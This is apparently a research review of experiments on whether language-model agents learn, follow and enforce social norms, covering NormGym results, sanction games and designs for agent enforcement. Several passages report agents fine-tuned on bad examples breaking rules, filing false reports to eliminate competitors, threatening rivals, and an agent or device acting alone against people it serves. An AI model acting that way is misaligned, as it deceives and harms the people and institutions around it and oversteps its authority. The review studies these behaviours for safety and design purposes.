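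The models had one advantage over a newcomer to an office, because they were told that a norm might apply and that they should try to infer it.

### Most of the difficulty is in finding out the rule

These are the joint success rates in the café, in per cent.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
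| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent overall.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56 per cent of the tests when it had to discover the norm and 9.3 per cent when the researchers told it the norm. The task, the penalties and the model were the same, so about five in six of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Once it knew the norm, it could usually find and take a permitted route. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model, but Opus 5 probably had a similar problem, since it scored 95.7 per cent for completing its tasks while often breaking the norm.

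The main obstacle for these agents, then, is learning what the norm is. Agents need this knowledge both to follow a norm and to enforce it, so better methods for learning it should help with both skills.

The human score of 88 per cent counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tests, not to measure how well people usually do. The score is consistent with at least one person succeeding on 22 of the 25 norms. If all the norms were equally hard, a typical person would need to succeed only about 41 per cent of the time for the best of four to reach that score. The true average could be much higher or lower, so these results don't show that people are better at these tests than Opus 5.

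What the language models learned carried over well to unfamiliar layouts. Opus 5's joint success fell only to 51.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 40.7, while the better of the two networks trained from scratch fell from 12.7 to 2.0 per cent. A rule in words, such as "leave by the left door", applies in a library as well as in a café, but a network trained in one café may have learned little more than which cells to avoid.

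All three leading models now have successors. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "a major step up from Opus 5" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), though its examples are mostly about software. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). There seem to be no published NormGym results for any of them yet. The newer models probably score higher than 55.3 per cent, given the gap between the small models and the large ones.

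### Learning from one's own violations

To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then improved little, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and seeing the penalties.

The agent's guesses about the norm improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, which the game shows by shirt colour. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty. Every real violation brings an immediate red cross, so one such move should have been enough to refute the guess. The model dropped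 it only when it was penalised itself.

Most people in the study said they relied on watching others, or relied equally on watching others and on learning from their own mistakes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learners also rely on watching others.

The difference between own and others' violations may come partly from how the models received the evidence. The text given to the model at each step stated whether its own agent had just been sanctioned, and a written memory recorded such steps. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as a red cross in the picture, for a single step. If the model missed the cross or didn't mention it in its reasoning, the evidence was lost. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm would also have removed this problem, because an agent that knows the rule doesn't need to notice who else gets a cross. Researchers could test whether the models failed partly at seeing the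 evidence, and not only at reasoning from it, by listing every agent's sanctions in the written memory.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studies a different kind of learning and suggests that language models can be quite ready to copy others. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs and could look at one another's latest choice. A simple hand-written algorithm earned more when it could watch others, but three fairly small language models did not clearly benefit. When one of these models saw an option better than anything it had found itself, it copied that option in 93 per cent of comparable cases, but its groups then stopped exploring. Copying a visible success is easier than inferring a rule from what nobody gets punished for, so this study doesn't show that better records would close the gap in NormGym.

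### Telling a norm from a habit

An agent that learns by watching may also copy behavior that no norm requires. Wynn and colleagues tested this with 48 invented norms about writing, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer joined two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response", so the newcomer could not benefit from their answers.

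The newcomer did not learn the norm from a record of the last ten discussions alone, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. It did better when a separate component edited its messages before they were sent, either by inferring the norm or by imitating the other agents' messages. The gains varied a lot with the norm and the model doing the editing.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it tended to copy these habits. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less. The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and added long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most newcomers ran short of words instead of becoming more selective, and both their accuracy and their compliance fell.

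GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight. This test was easier because the model had already shown it could learn these norms, and because a red cross appears right after the offending move, whereas "No response" doesn't show which part of a message was wrong.

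Even successful models accepted rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43 per cent of them as unsupported additions. In one case Opus 5 described the shape of the queue correctly, then added areas to keep out of and a particular way to the exit. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made mistakes. People who checked a sample of its scores for overall accuracy agreed with about 70 per cent of them, but they had seen its reasons first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

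Such additions would do more harm if the agent had to enforce them, as would the mistaken rules that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners accepted. Joint success is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the norm well enough to judge others.

### Training a small model to act and to judge

Li and colleagues also asked whether training could make a model better at learning new norms. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate copy for each family of norms, so the test norms were new but similar in kind to the training norms.

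There were four kinds of training, and each example included a history of the episode so far.

- In norm selection, the model picked the norm from a list.
- In compliant action, it chose the newcomer's next move. Only the best permitted moves counted as correct.
- In norm judgment, it saw a move that another agent was about to make and decided whether the move would break the norm.
- In the combined training, half the examples were compliant action and half were norm judgment.

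For each example the model produced four answers, and the training made each answer more or less likely according to

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the other three

If one of four answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33 (ignoring a small bonus for correct formatting).

All four kinds of training improved the model at what it was trained to do, but little of the improvement carried over to the full game, where the model had to enter the café, discover a new norm in 200 steps and then follow it. The success counts below are calculated from the percentages, based on three tests for each of 17 norms.

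| Training | Correct on the trained task (before → after) | Task success in the full game | Joint success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.5% | 0.0% (0 of 51) |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 33.3% | 3.9% (2 of 51) |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 43.1% | 2.0% (1 of 51) |
| Norm judgment | 53.4% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% (0 of 51) |
| Action and judgment | 39.7% → 70.2% | 44.1% | 13.7% (7 of 51) |

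Task success gives half credit for finishing one of the two parts.

Training a model to judge others seemed to improve its compliance a fair amount when combined with practice at acting, but not on its own. The result for judgment alone is weak evidence, because that model skipped a step that came first in the other three kinds of training: imitating successful episodes played by language models. Its task success was the same as the untrained model's, and a model that seldom reaches the exit can't show whether it has learned which exit is forbidden. Giving the judgment-only model the same imitation training first would make the comparison fair.

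The comparison between compliant action and the combined training is better. Both models had the head start and finished about the same share of their tasks, so the combined model did better because it broke the norm less often. It had also seen only half as many examples of choosing a move. If the benefit is real, practice at judging others improved its compliance more than the extra practice at complying would have.

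The difference between the two models, seven successes against one, may not be real. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6 per cent of the time. But the tests are not independent, because each norm accounts for three of them, so the seven successes could come from as few as three norms. Li and colleagues also trained each model only once, and a second run might have come out differently.

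Still, judging could plausibly help by making credit assignment easier. In compliant action, a move can get no reward because it breaks the norm, bumps into somebody or is slow, and the reward doesn't distinguish between these causes. On many steps, the best move is presumably the same whatever the norm is. In norm judgment, the reward depends only on whether the move breaks the norm, so the model has to work out the norm to do well.

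If this explanation is right, a model that practised judging its own possible moves, without making them, should improve just as much as one that judged somebody else's. Adding norm selection to compliant action might also work. Li and colleagues didn't try either, so their result can't show whether the benefit comes from judging others in particular or from any exercise that concentrates on the norm.

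The combined model was also at least as good at each task as the models that trained on that task alone. It judged 83.6 per cent of moves correctly, against 79.9 per cent for the judgment-only model, and chose a correct move 56.9 per cent of the time, against 55.7 per cent for the acting-only model. It is hard to tell whether practice at acting improved its judgment, because only the combined model had the head start.

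None of the training made the models noticeably better at learning from others during the game. Their guesses at the norm barely changed after another agent imposed a sanction or complied. This is odd for the models trained on judgment, since their training examples came entirely from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. They may have learned to use such evidence when asked about a particular move, but not to look for it while pursuing their own task.

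The results might differ considerably for a larger model. The small one completed so few tasks that its joint success would have stayed below 45 per cent even if it had known the norms perfectly, and Li and colleagues didn't report how it did when told the norm. Testing a model like Opus 5, which already completes nearly every task, would show much more clearly how much practice at judging helps.

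### Judging is only one step of enforcing

Agents in NormGym cannot sanction each other, so norm judgment covers only classifying an act as a violation. The experiment leaves out the decision to respond and the response itself.

Even at classifying moves, these models were not accurate enough to enforce a norm. Half of the moves in the judgment test were violations, but violations are rare in a community that mostly keeps its norms. Suppose one move in 20 breaks the norm and the combined model is equally accurate on permitted and forbidden moves. Out of 1,000 moves, it would correctly object to about 42 of the 50 violations and wrongly object to about 156 of the 950 permitted moves. Nearly four in five of its objections would be mistaken. In the berry world, where punishing is worthwhile only if at least 57 per cent of targets are violators, such an agent would do better never to punish.

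## Do language-model agents that follow rules also enforce them well?

Agents in NormGym could judge one another's moves but could not act on those judgments. Other researchers have let language-model agents report or punish each other. In their experiments, how well an agent followed rules poorly predicted how accurately it enforced them. Some rule-breakers reported violations accurately when they benefited from doing so, and some fairly cooperative models punished other cooperators.

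### Reporting rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, placed agents in three competitive settings for 15 rounds. In the first, agents advertised products on social media, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked. In the second, chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer that simulated users preferred. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, where overfishing shrank the stock for everyone. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and every agent received them in its prompt. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules. At first, the software immediately removed any reported agent, which then earned nothing more.

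All the agents ran on the same language model, but the researchers fine-tuned half of them on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved adverts, chatbots or fish. They fine-tuned the other half in the same way on good advice and secure code.

The badly trained agents broke the rules more often in all three settings. In marketing and the chatbot contest, a much larger share of their reports were false, and the software removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. But at the lake, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate.

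Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the agents stood to gain. An advertiser benefits when any rival disappears, honest or not. An agent at the lake loses fish to those who overfish, so it gains most by reporting them. Some badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors, and none of the good agents did. But the agents can't have been calculating their gains very carefully, because they filed false reports about as often with 64 competitors as with 16.

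Accurate reporting may also have been easier in the fishing setting. Every agent sees everyone's catch, whereas judging an advert means deciding whether a claim is deceptive. If most agents overfish, even a random report will usually be right. Accuracy still wasn't guaranteed, because agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs, but didn't mention reports, filed far more false reports at the lake than the fine-tuned agents did. Within three rounds, their reports had removed most of the population.

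The lake therefore provides fairly good evidence that agents can enforce rules accurately without following them. The same agents broke the rules and accurately reported others for breaking them, so they could evidently recognise a violation. They probably made false reports elsewhere because they lacked a motive to be accurate, not because they didn't know the rules. One explanation for all three settings is that bad training made the agents more willing to pursue their own advantage, and accurate reporting served that advantage only at the lake.

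Some of the reports counted as false in the accuracy measure may have been correct, though, because the language model that decided who had broken the rules tended to miss violations that a more expensive checker found.

### Checking the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways to limit the damage from false reports. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before the software removed anyone. A stricter version also removed the reporter if the checker rejected the report.

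Two other versions kept a reliability score for each agent. If an agent has filed *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones, its score is

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The software adds up the scores of everyone who has reported a particular agent, and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to make the same report.

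An agent could exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. After five of each, its score is still 7/13, or 0.54. To prevent this, the last version makes each false report count for more than the one before. The first adds *k* to the denominator, the second adds 2*k*, the third 3*k* and so on. If *k* is 3, the same agent's score falls to 7/53, or 0.13. It takes two agents with a score of 0.54 to trigger a check, but six with a score of 0.13.

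The table shows how well each version removed violators while sparing compliant agents when the bad agents were the fine-tuned ones. Higher scores are better, and removing agents at random would score 1.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A checker decides | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| A checker decides, and a rejected reporter is removed | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
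| Reliability scores determine when to check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt also tested three kinds of agent whose prompts made them behave badly, which made 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12. Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best in several cases where prompts encouraged agents to abuse the system. But this method did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots, because good agents also filed some mistaken reports and the checker made errors. Agents that follow the rules can therefore still enforce them unreliably.

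Reliability scores work like a metanorm against careless or dishonest reporting. They protect the group mainly by taking influence away from agents with a bad record. The results measure which agents the software removed, so they can't show whether any agent learned to report more honestly.

### Paying to punish

These agents lost nothing directly by filing a report. When punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, a selfish agent should leave it to others, as Dasgupta and Musolesi's simple learners did, but many language models punish anyway.

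*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 people. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could pay a set price of between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price rose. The models punished more often overall. Their punishment rose sharply at a split of 16 to 14 and stayed high for more unequal splits. The price generally affected them less than people, although the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came closer to people.

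In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o punished every time until the researchers gave them distinct personas.

Points have no value to these models outside the game, and their training data includes a great deal of human writing that condemns unfairness. They therefore haven't solved second-order free-riding in the way a selfish learner would have to. Anagnou and Salge distinguish the stakes a prompt gives an agent from those it inherits through training. A model that gives up most of its points to punish a 16–14 split seems to be acting on inherited stakes.

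In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. According to a summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), reasoning models often avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode, while some other models joined it and cooperated.

Agents that are willing to punish may also choose the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 play a ten-round public-goods game with the same common pot and 20-token allowance as in Weber and colleagues' experiment. In one version, players could pay 1 token after each round of contributions to take 3 from another player. This option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among people, but it lowered them among models of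 every size.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. Revenge, which sometimes leads people to punish cooperators, doesn't explain this result, because being punished in one round hardly predicted punishing others in the next.

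The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but it contributed the least itself. Across the six sizes, models that contributed more when nobody could punish also tended to punish contributors more (a correlation of about 0.88, calculated from the table). Six sizes of one model are too few to establish a pattern, and Teo warns that the choice of targets was unstable and changed with the wording. The instructions also explained the payoffs without saying that anyone ought to contribute, so some of the models may not have treated contributing as a norm. Still, the results don't support the idea that a cooperative model will enforce cooperation.

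### What models expect others to do

An enforcer also needs to know the metanorms. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) was an early attempt to see whether language models produce them. It adapted Axelrod's game for groups of seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test honestly or cheat for about 30 extra points. The software then revealed who had cheated, and the agents discussed it. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt gave each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness.

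Agents punished most when both levels were high, but even then the ten runs differed widely. In some runs, nobody punished anybody. In two, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating because they judged that such punishment disrupted order. In two others, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheater.

Horiguchi and colleagues call the agents' response in the runs where nearly everyone cheated a kind of metanorm. It is a norm about punishing, but it protects violators, which is the opposite effect of Axelrod's metanorm of punishing agents that let violations pass. The agents' prompts had told them to be vengeful, and GPT-4's training data presumably includes many accounts of groups that turn on informers. The result shows that a language model can produce a metanorm in conversation, but not that it learned one from being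 punished.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of metanorms more directly in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They asked 871 Americans how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should react to 450 everyday violations. Participants expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of answers for family and close friends, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35, 12.5 and 8 per cent respectively.

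The researchers asked six models the same questions, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models expected more sanctions than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. For example, if a visitor to an office saw somebody jump the coffee queue, such a model would overestimate how likely the visitor was to say something.

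The models were also worse at predicting whether strangers would sanction a violation than whether friends would. The scoring method probably explains part of this gap. The score combines the share of real sanctions that a model predicts with the share of its predicted sanctions that occur, and it usually falls when sanctions are rarer, even if the model distinguishes sanctioned from unsanctioned violations equally well.

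GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts themselves much as people did, so misjudging the acts can't be the main reason the models expected too many sanctions. This is fairly good evidence that a model can know what a norm forbids without knowing how people respond to violations. However, the participants reported what they expected, not what they had seen people do. Rai and colleagues point out that people may also overestimate how much others punish, in which case the models' expectations are even less accurate. Newer models may do better.

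This mistake, like believing in a rule that nobody holds, would do more harm when an agent enforces rules than when it follows them. It gives the agent an extra reason to behave well, but could also lead it to rebuke people whom everyone else would leave alone.

### Does being sanctioned teach a language model to comply?

Sanctions could change a language-model agent in two ways. Its developers could use them to update the network's weights, as the training algorithm did in the berry world, and the change would carry over to every later conversation. Or the sanction could enter the agent's context, the text it is currently working from, and influence the agent only while it stays there. An agent may also follow a rule without learning from sanctions, because its training had already inclined it to follow the rule.

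Following rules and enforcing them are easy to confuse. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise for a violation and promise to change but then behave as before, so researchers need to measure what it does next.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did this in a simulated town with ten agents, all built on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and an offender paid a penalty if the report was proven. In five runs, the software proved reports at rates based on how often police in New South Wales solve such crimes. In five other runs, it used a signed record of every action, which could prove any report of a real crime. Each run lasted two simulated days.

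Offenders seemed to learn nothing from sanctions. They committed another crime after 18 of 21 sanctions in the runs without the record and after 31 of 36 in the runs with it, typically one simulated hour later. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended, when there was hardly any time to reoffend.

However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It was prompted to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. A sanction may therefore have given Anchor what it was prompted to seek. In an earlier experiment, where few victims reported crimes, Anchor committed 152 crimes with no enforcement and about 250 under each kind of enforcement, but the runs varied so much that this increase could be due to chance.

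Agents also had an incentive to commit crimes. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven, so intimidation was worthwhile unless more than 38 per cent of cases led to a sanction. About 14 per cent of all crimes led to a sanction without the record, and 31 per cent did with it. At those rates, even an agent that learned perfectly from experience would have kept intimidating others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models can't learn compliance from sanctions.

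The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs without the signed record and 11 in the runs with it. They received only three sanctions in total, so they can't have learned much from their own punishment. They may have learned from seeing Anchor punished, but their prompts also told them that a reported crime would always be proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who helped design the recording system they were testing, acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of guaranteed proof from the effect of telling the agents about it.

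The agents seem to have learned little about enforcement either. In another experiment, they belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town and rejected every complaint against its own members. From the first day to the second, crimes against agents in the other two organisations rose from 11 to 21, and complaints from those agents rose from 3 to 24. A trial-and-error learner would tend to give up an action that never worked. These agents probably reported crimes because training had made reporting seem the right response, or because their prompts told them, falsely, that reports would be proven.

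Language models also seem to adjust less than people during a game. In the public-goods game without punishment, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while Teo found that the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports that eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched them by the end. These results would fit models that start with a habit from training and then change it too little. The habit may not be very stable, though, since listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

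A single sentence about how others punish violations can still have a large effect on whether a model complies. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier for a company under a regulation that required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34 per cent. The model seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule.

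The researchers then stated the regulation more neutrally, kept the small fine, and told the models that a peer company had been fined. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent, and Gemini's from 12 to 80. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, but changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

A change in the models' estimate of the risk can't fully explain the rise, because even if the $2,400 fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled out the saving, and the certified suppliers were also slower and of lower quality. The news may have led the models to infer that the authorities took the regulation seriously. If so, the fine worked partly as evidence of the norm, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest sanctions can.

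This effect came entirely from the context. If the sentence about the other company were removed from the prompt, the models would presumably go back to the cheaper supplier. But the berry agents still avoided the pink berry when alone in an empty room, because punishment had changed their weights. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by updating the weights of half the sanctioned agents using their own histories, clearing every agent's context, and checking which agents still complied in a town where nobody could report them.

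## How should agents that learn norms be designed and tested?

An agent can follow all of its group's rules and still report the wrong people. Developers therefore have to decide whether an agent should enforce norms at all and, if it should, test enforcement separately from compliance. The evidence so far, mostly from small simulations, favours an agent that uses one model of the norms for both tasks, needs more certainty to act against others than to restrain itself, and leaves punishment to an institution that checks its reports.

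### Four designs

| Design | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on everything | Practice at one skill may improve the other | Bad training in one area can damage both skills |
| A shared model of the norms, with separate decisions about obeying and enforcing | A correction reaches both skills, and enforcement can require more certainty | A mistaken rule reaches both skills too |
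| An agent that complies and leaves sanctions to an institution | The agent can't punish innocent people itself | Violations that nobody reports go unpunished, and the institution may be unfair |
| Extra practice at enforcing harmless rules | More experience of spotting violations and responding to them | The agent may become too ready to punish |

The berry agents used a single policy for everything. For language models, the main evidence for this design is that Li and colleagues' small model seemed to comply better after practising both acting and judging than after practising only acting. That result is based on a handful of successes, and there is stronger evidence that the design is risky. When Ye and Steinhardt trained their agents on bad examples, the agents broke more rules and, in two of the three settings, reported less honestly. Their false reports increased as the number of bad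 examples rose from 1,000 to 20,000. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in those two settings after the same kind of training.

If an agent uses the same model of the norms to obey them and to punish violations, its designer can require more certainty for punishing than for obeying. The berry-world payoffs would justify this if the group punished most violations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners and Vinitsky and colleagues' sanction classifier both have parts of this design, but neither experiment tested one agent's model on both tasks. The design also would not protect a language model from bad training if the same weights made both decisions.

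Learning a mistaken rule could affect both how an agent follows norms and how it enforces them. In an example from Wynn and colleagues, a group enforced only one rule, that every message must include a certain symbol. Individual members also had habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish". A newcomer described the norm in writing as requiring the symbol and all the habits. Following this description would make the newcomer's messages slightly odd, but enforcing it would mean punishing others for leaving out "velmish". Wynn and colleagues suggest that future agents should ask whether the group would still have sanctioned a message if one feature had been different. A cautious agent could follow any norm it suspects exists, but enforce only those it has seen someone sanctioned for breaking.

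The evidence for involving an institution comes from Ye and Steinhardt's comparison of ways to handle reports. Having a language model check each report worked better than acting on every report in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, and equally well in the other. The checker had only 0.6 billion parameters, so even a weak check seems to help. The agents still had to report violations, so the result supports separating reporting from punishing but doesn't show that agents can ignore violations. The groups with sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* don't test this design, because their members do the punishing themselves, using tokens they receive for that purpose.

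An institution also depends on what people tell it. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, most crimes went unpunished even with the signed record, presumably because nobody reported them.

Practice on harmless rules has the weakest support for language models. The silly rule sped up learning in the berry world, where agents started with no ability to punish and every violation left the same mark. Many language models will already punish, but have difficulty choosing the right target and response. They might benefit more from practising on a mix of violations and harmless but unusual behaviour, with a reward for leaving the harmless behaviour alone.

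### Why agents might need to enforce norms

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, and two co-authors argue that AI agents should help enforce norms. In their view, courts and police can't maintain a social order unless ordinary people also criticise, avoid or refuse to deal with violators. An AI agent that chooses suppliers for a retailer could refuse to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. If such agents replaced human buyers and never refused, the firm would have less reason to obey the courts.

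The same thing could happen at the coffee machine, where jumping the queue was worthwhile unless the chance of a remark was above 40 per cent. Suppose one bystander is usually present and speaks up half the time, which is enough to deter queue-jumpers. If robots that never object replace a quarter of these bystanders, the chance of a remark falls to 37.5 per cent and jumping the queue becomes worthwhile again, even though people are as willing to speak up as before. The effect depends on how much enforcement there was at the start. If bystanders spoke up 90 per cent of the time, robots would have to replace more than half of them before jumping the queue became worthwhile.

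Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to enforce whatever they like, for example by pressing suppliers to support or oppose a political party. They propose new institutions that agents could ask, when making a decision, how the community would classify an act.

*Reading the Room*, which Hadfield also co-wrote, argues that agents must learn norms from sanctions because norms are too numerous, too arbitrary and too quick to change for developers to teach them all in advance. This is a good argument for agents that notice sanctions, but it doesn't show that agents should impose them, and the newcomer in the experiments never does. Somebody has to, though, because if every member of the group behaved like that newcomer, nobody would reply "No response" to a violation, and the next newcomer would have no sanctions to learn from.

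Wynn and colleagues also warn that an agent good at picking up unspoken conventions could use them to blend into a group and manipulate it.

### Why developers might restrict enforcement

In guidance for its Claude models, first published in January 2026, Anthropic considers an agent that finds evidence of a massive fraud by the company it works for. Anthropic generally wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue, and to act independently only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high. The agent may not know about an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It often can't check the facts or consult a colleague, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it.

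Anthropic also points out that an AI system can repeat one error across many conversations. A guard who misunderstands a rule turns away the wrong customers at one shop, but a model working in a thousand shops could make the same mistake at all of them on the same day.

An agent may correctly identify a violation but have no authority to punish it. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. The researchers asked people whether they would help to enforce a ruling, for example that a thief must hand over three goats. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had broken the rules by not announcing their meeting in every village. The researchers were still analysing their data at the time of the interview, but the finding suggests that an enforcer needs to know who made a ruling and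 how, as well as what the accused did.

An AI agent's authority is harder to establish because the agent answers both to the company that made it and to the person using it. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) discuss a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. Even if the detection is correct, it isn't clear that a device in a private home should report it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command, because if they chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of the social good, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This concern would be stronger if a model punished people on the same basis.

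Agents that enforce norms may also face retaliation. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few badly trained agents threaten competitors or try to recruit others to file reports. Slavkovik and colleagues propose replacing a reporter's name with a pseudonym, allowing only investigators to look up the real name, and logging each lookup. A reporter that always used the same pseudonym could still build up the record of earlier reports that reliability scores depend on.

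Finally, some rules deserve to change, or were never meant to cover every case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. The moderator detects the word correctly but misses the purpose of the rule. The paper suggests that agents should consider whether they could justify enforcing a rule to everyone it affects. An agent that learns only from past sanctions can't do this, and would help to preserve harmful norms like the one in Abbink and colleagues' experiment. Hadfield and her co-authors would let communities change their rules through the institutions that agents consult, which works only if agents keep consulting them instead of relying on what they learned earlier.

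These objections are stronger when an agent takes something away from others than when it only declines to help. Hadfield and Anthropic largely agree about declining to help. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anybody seize power illegitimately, because such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many people. But a refusal can be a severe sanction. If one model did the buying for thousands of retailers, a supplier it wrongly avoided could go out of business, so suppliers would need a way to appeal.

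Agents could also report violations instead of punishing them. Slavkovik and colleagues outline a scheme in which an agent first reports to an internal compliance office, but can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if that fails or the case is urgent. The institution screens each report before it opens an investigation. The researchers designed the scheme for reports about an agent's own maker and have not tested it, and they note that liability for a wrongful report is still legally unsettled. Still, this seems a better starting point than letting agents punish people directly, because somebody can correct a mistaken report before it does much harm.

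### What to measure

A test of an agent that learns norms should give at least four results.

| Skill | Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Success without violations | Share of tests in which the agent finishes its task and breaks no rule, including tests where nobody can see it |
| Enforcement | Violations caught | Violations it responds to, divided by violations it could observe |
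| Enforcement | Wrongful punishment | Permitted acts it punishes, divided by permitted acts it could observe |
| Enforcement | Proportionality | Share of its responses to violations that a panel of people considers neither too harsh nor too mild |

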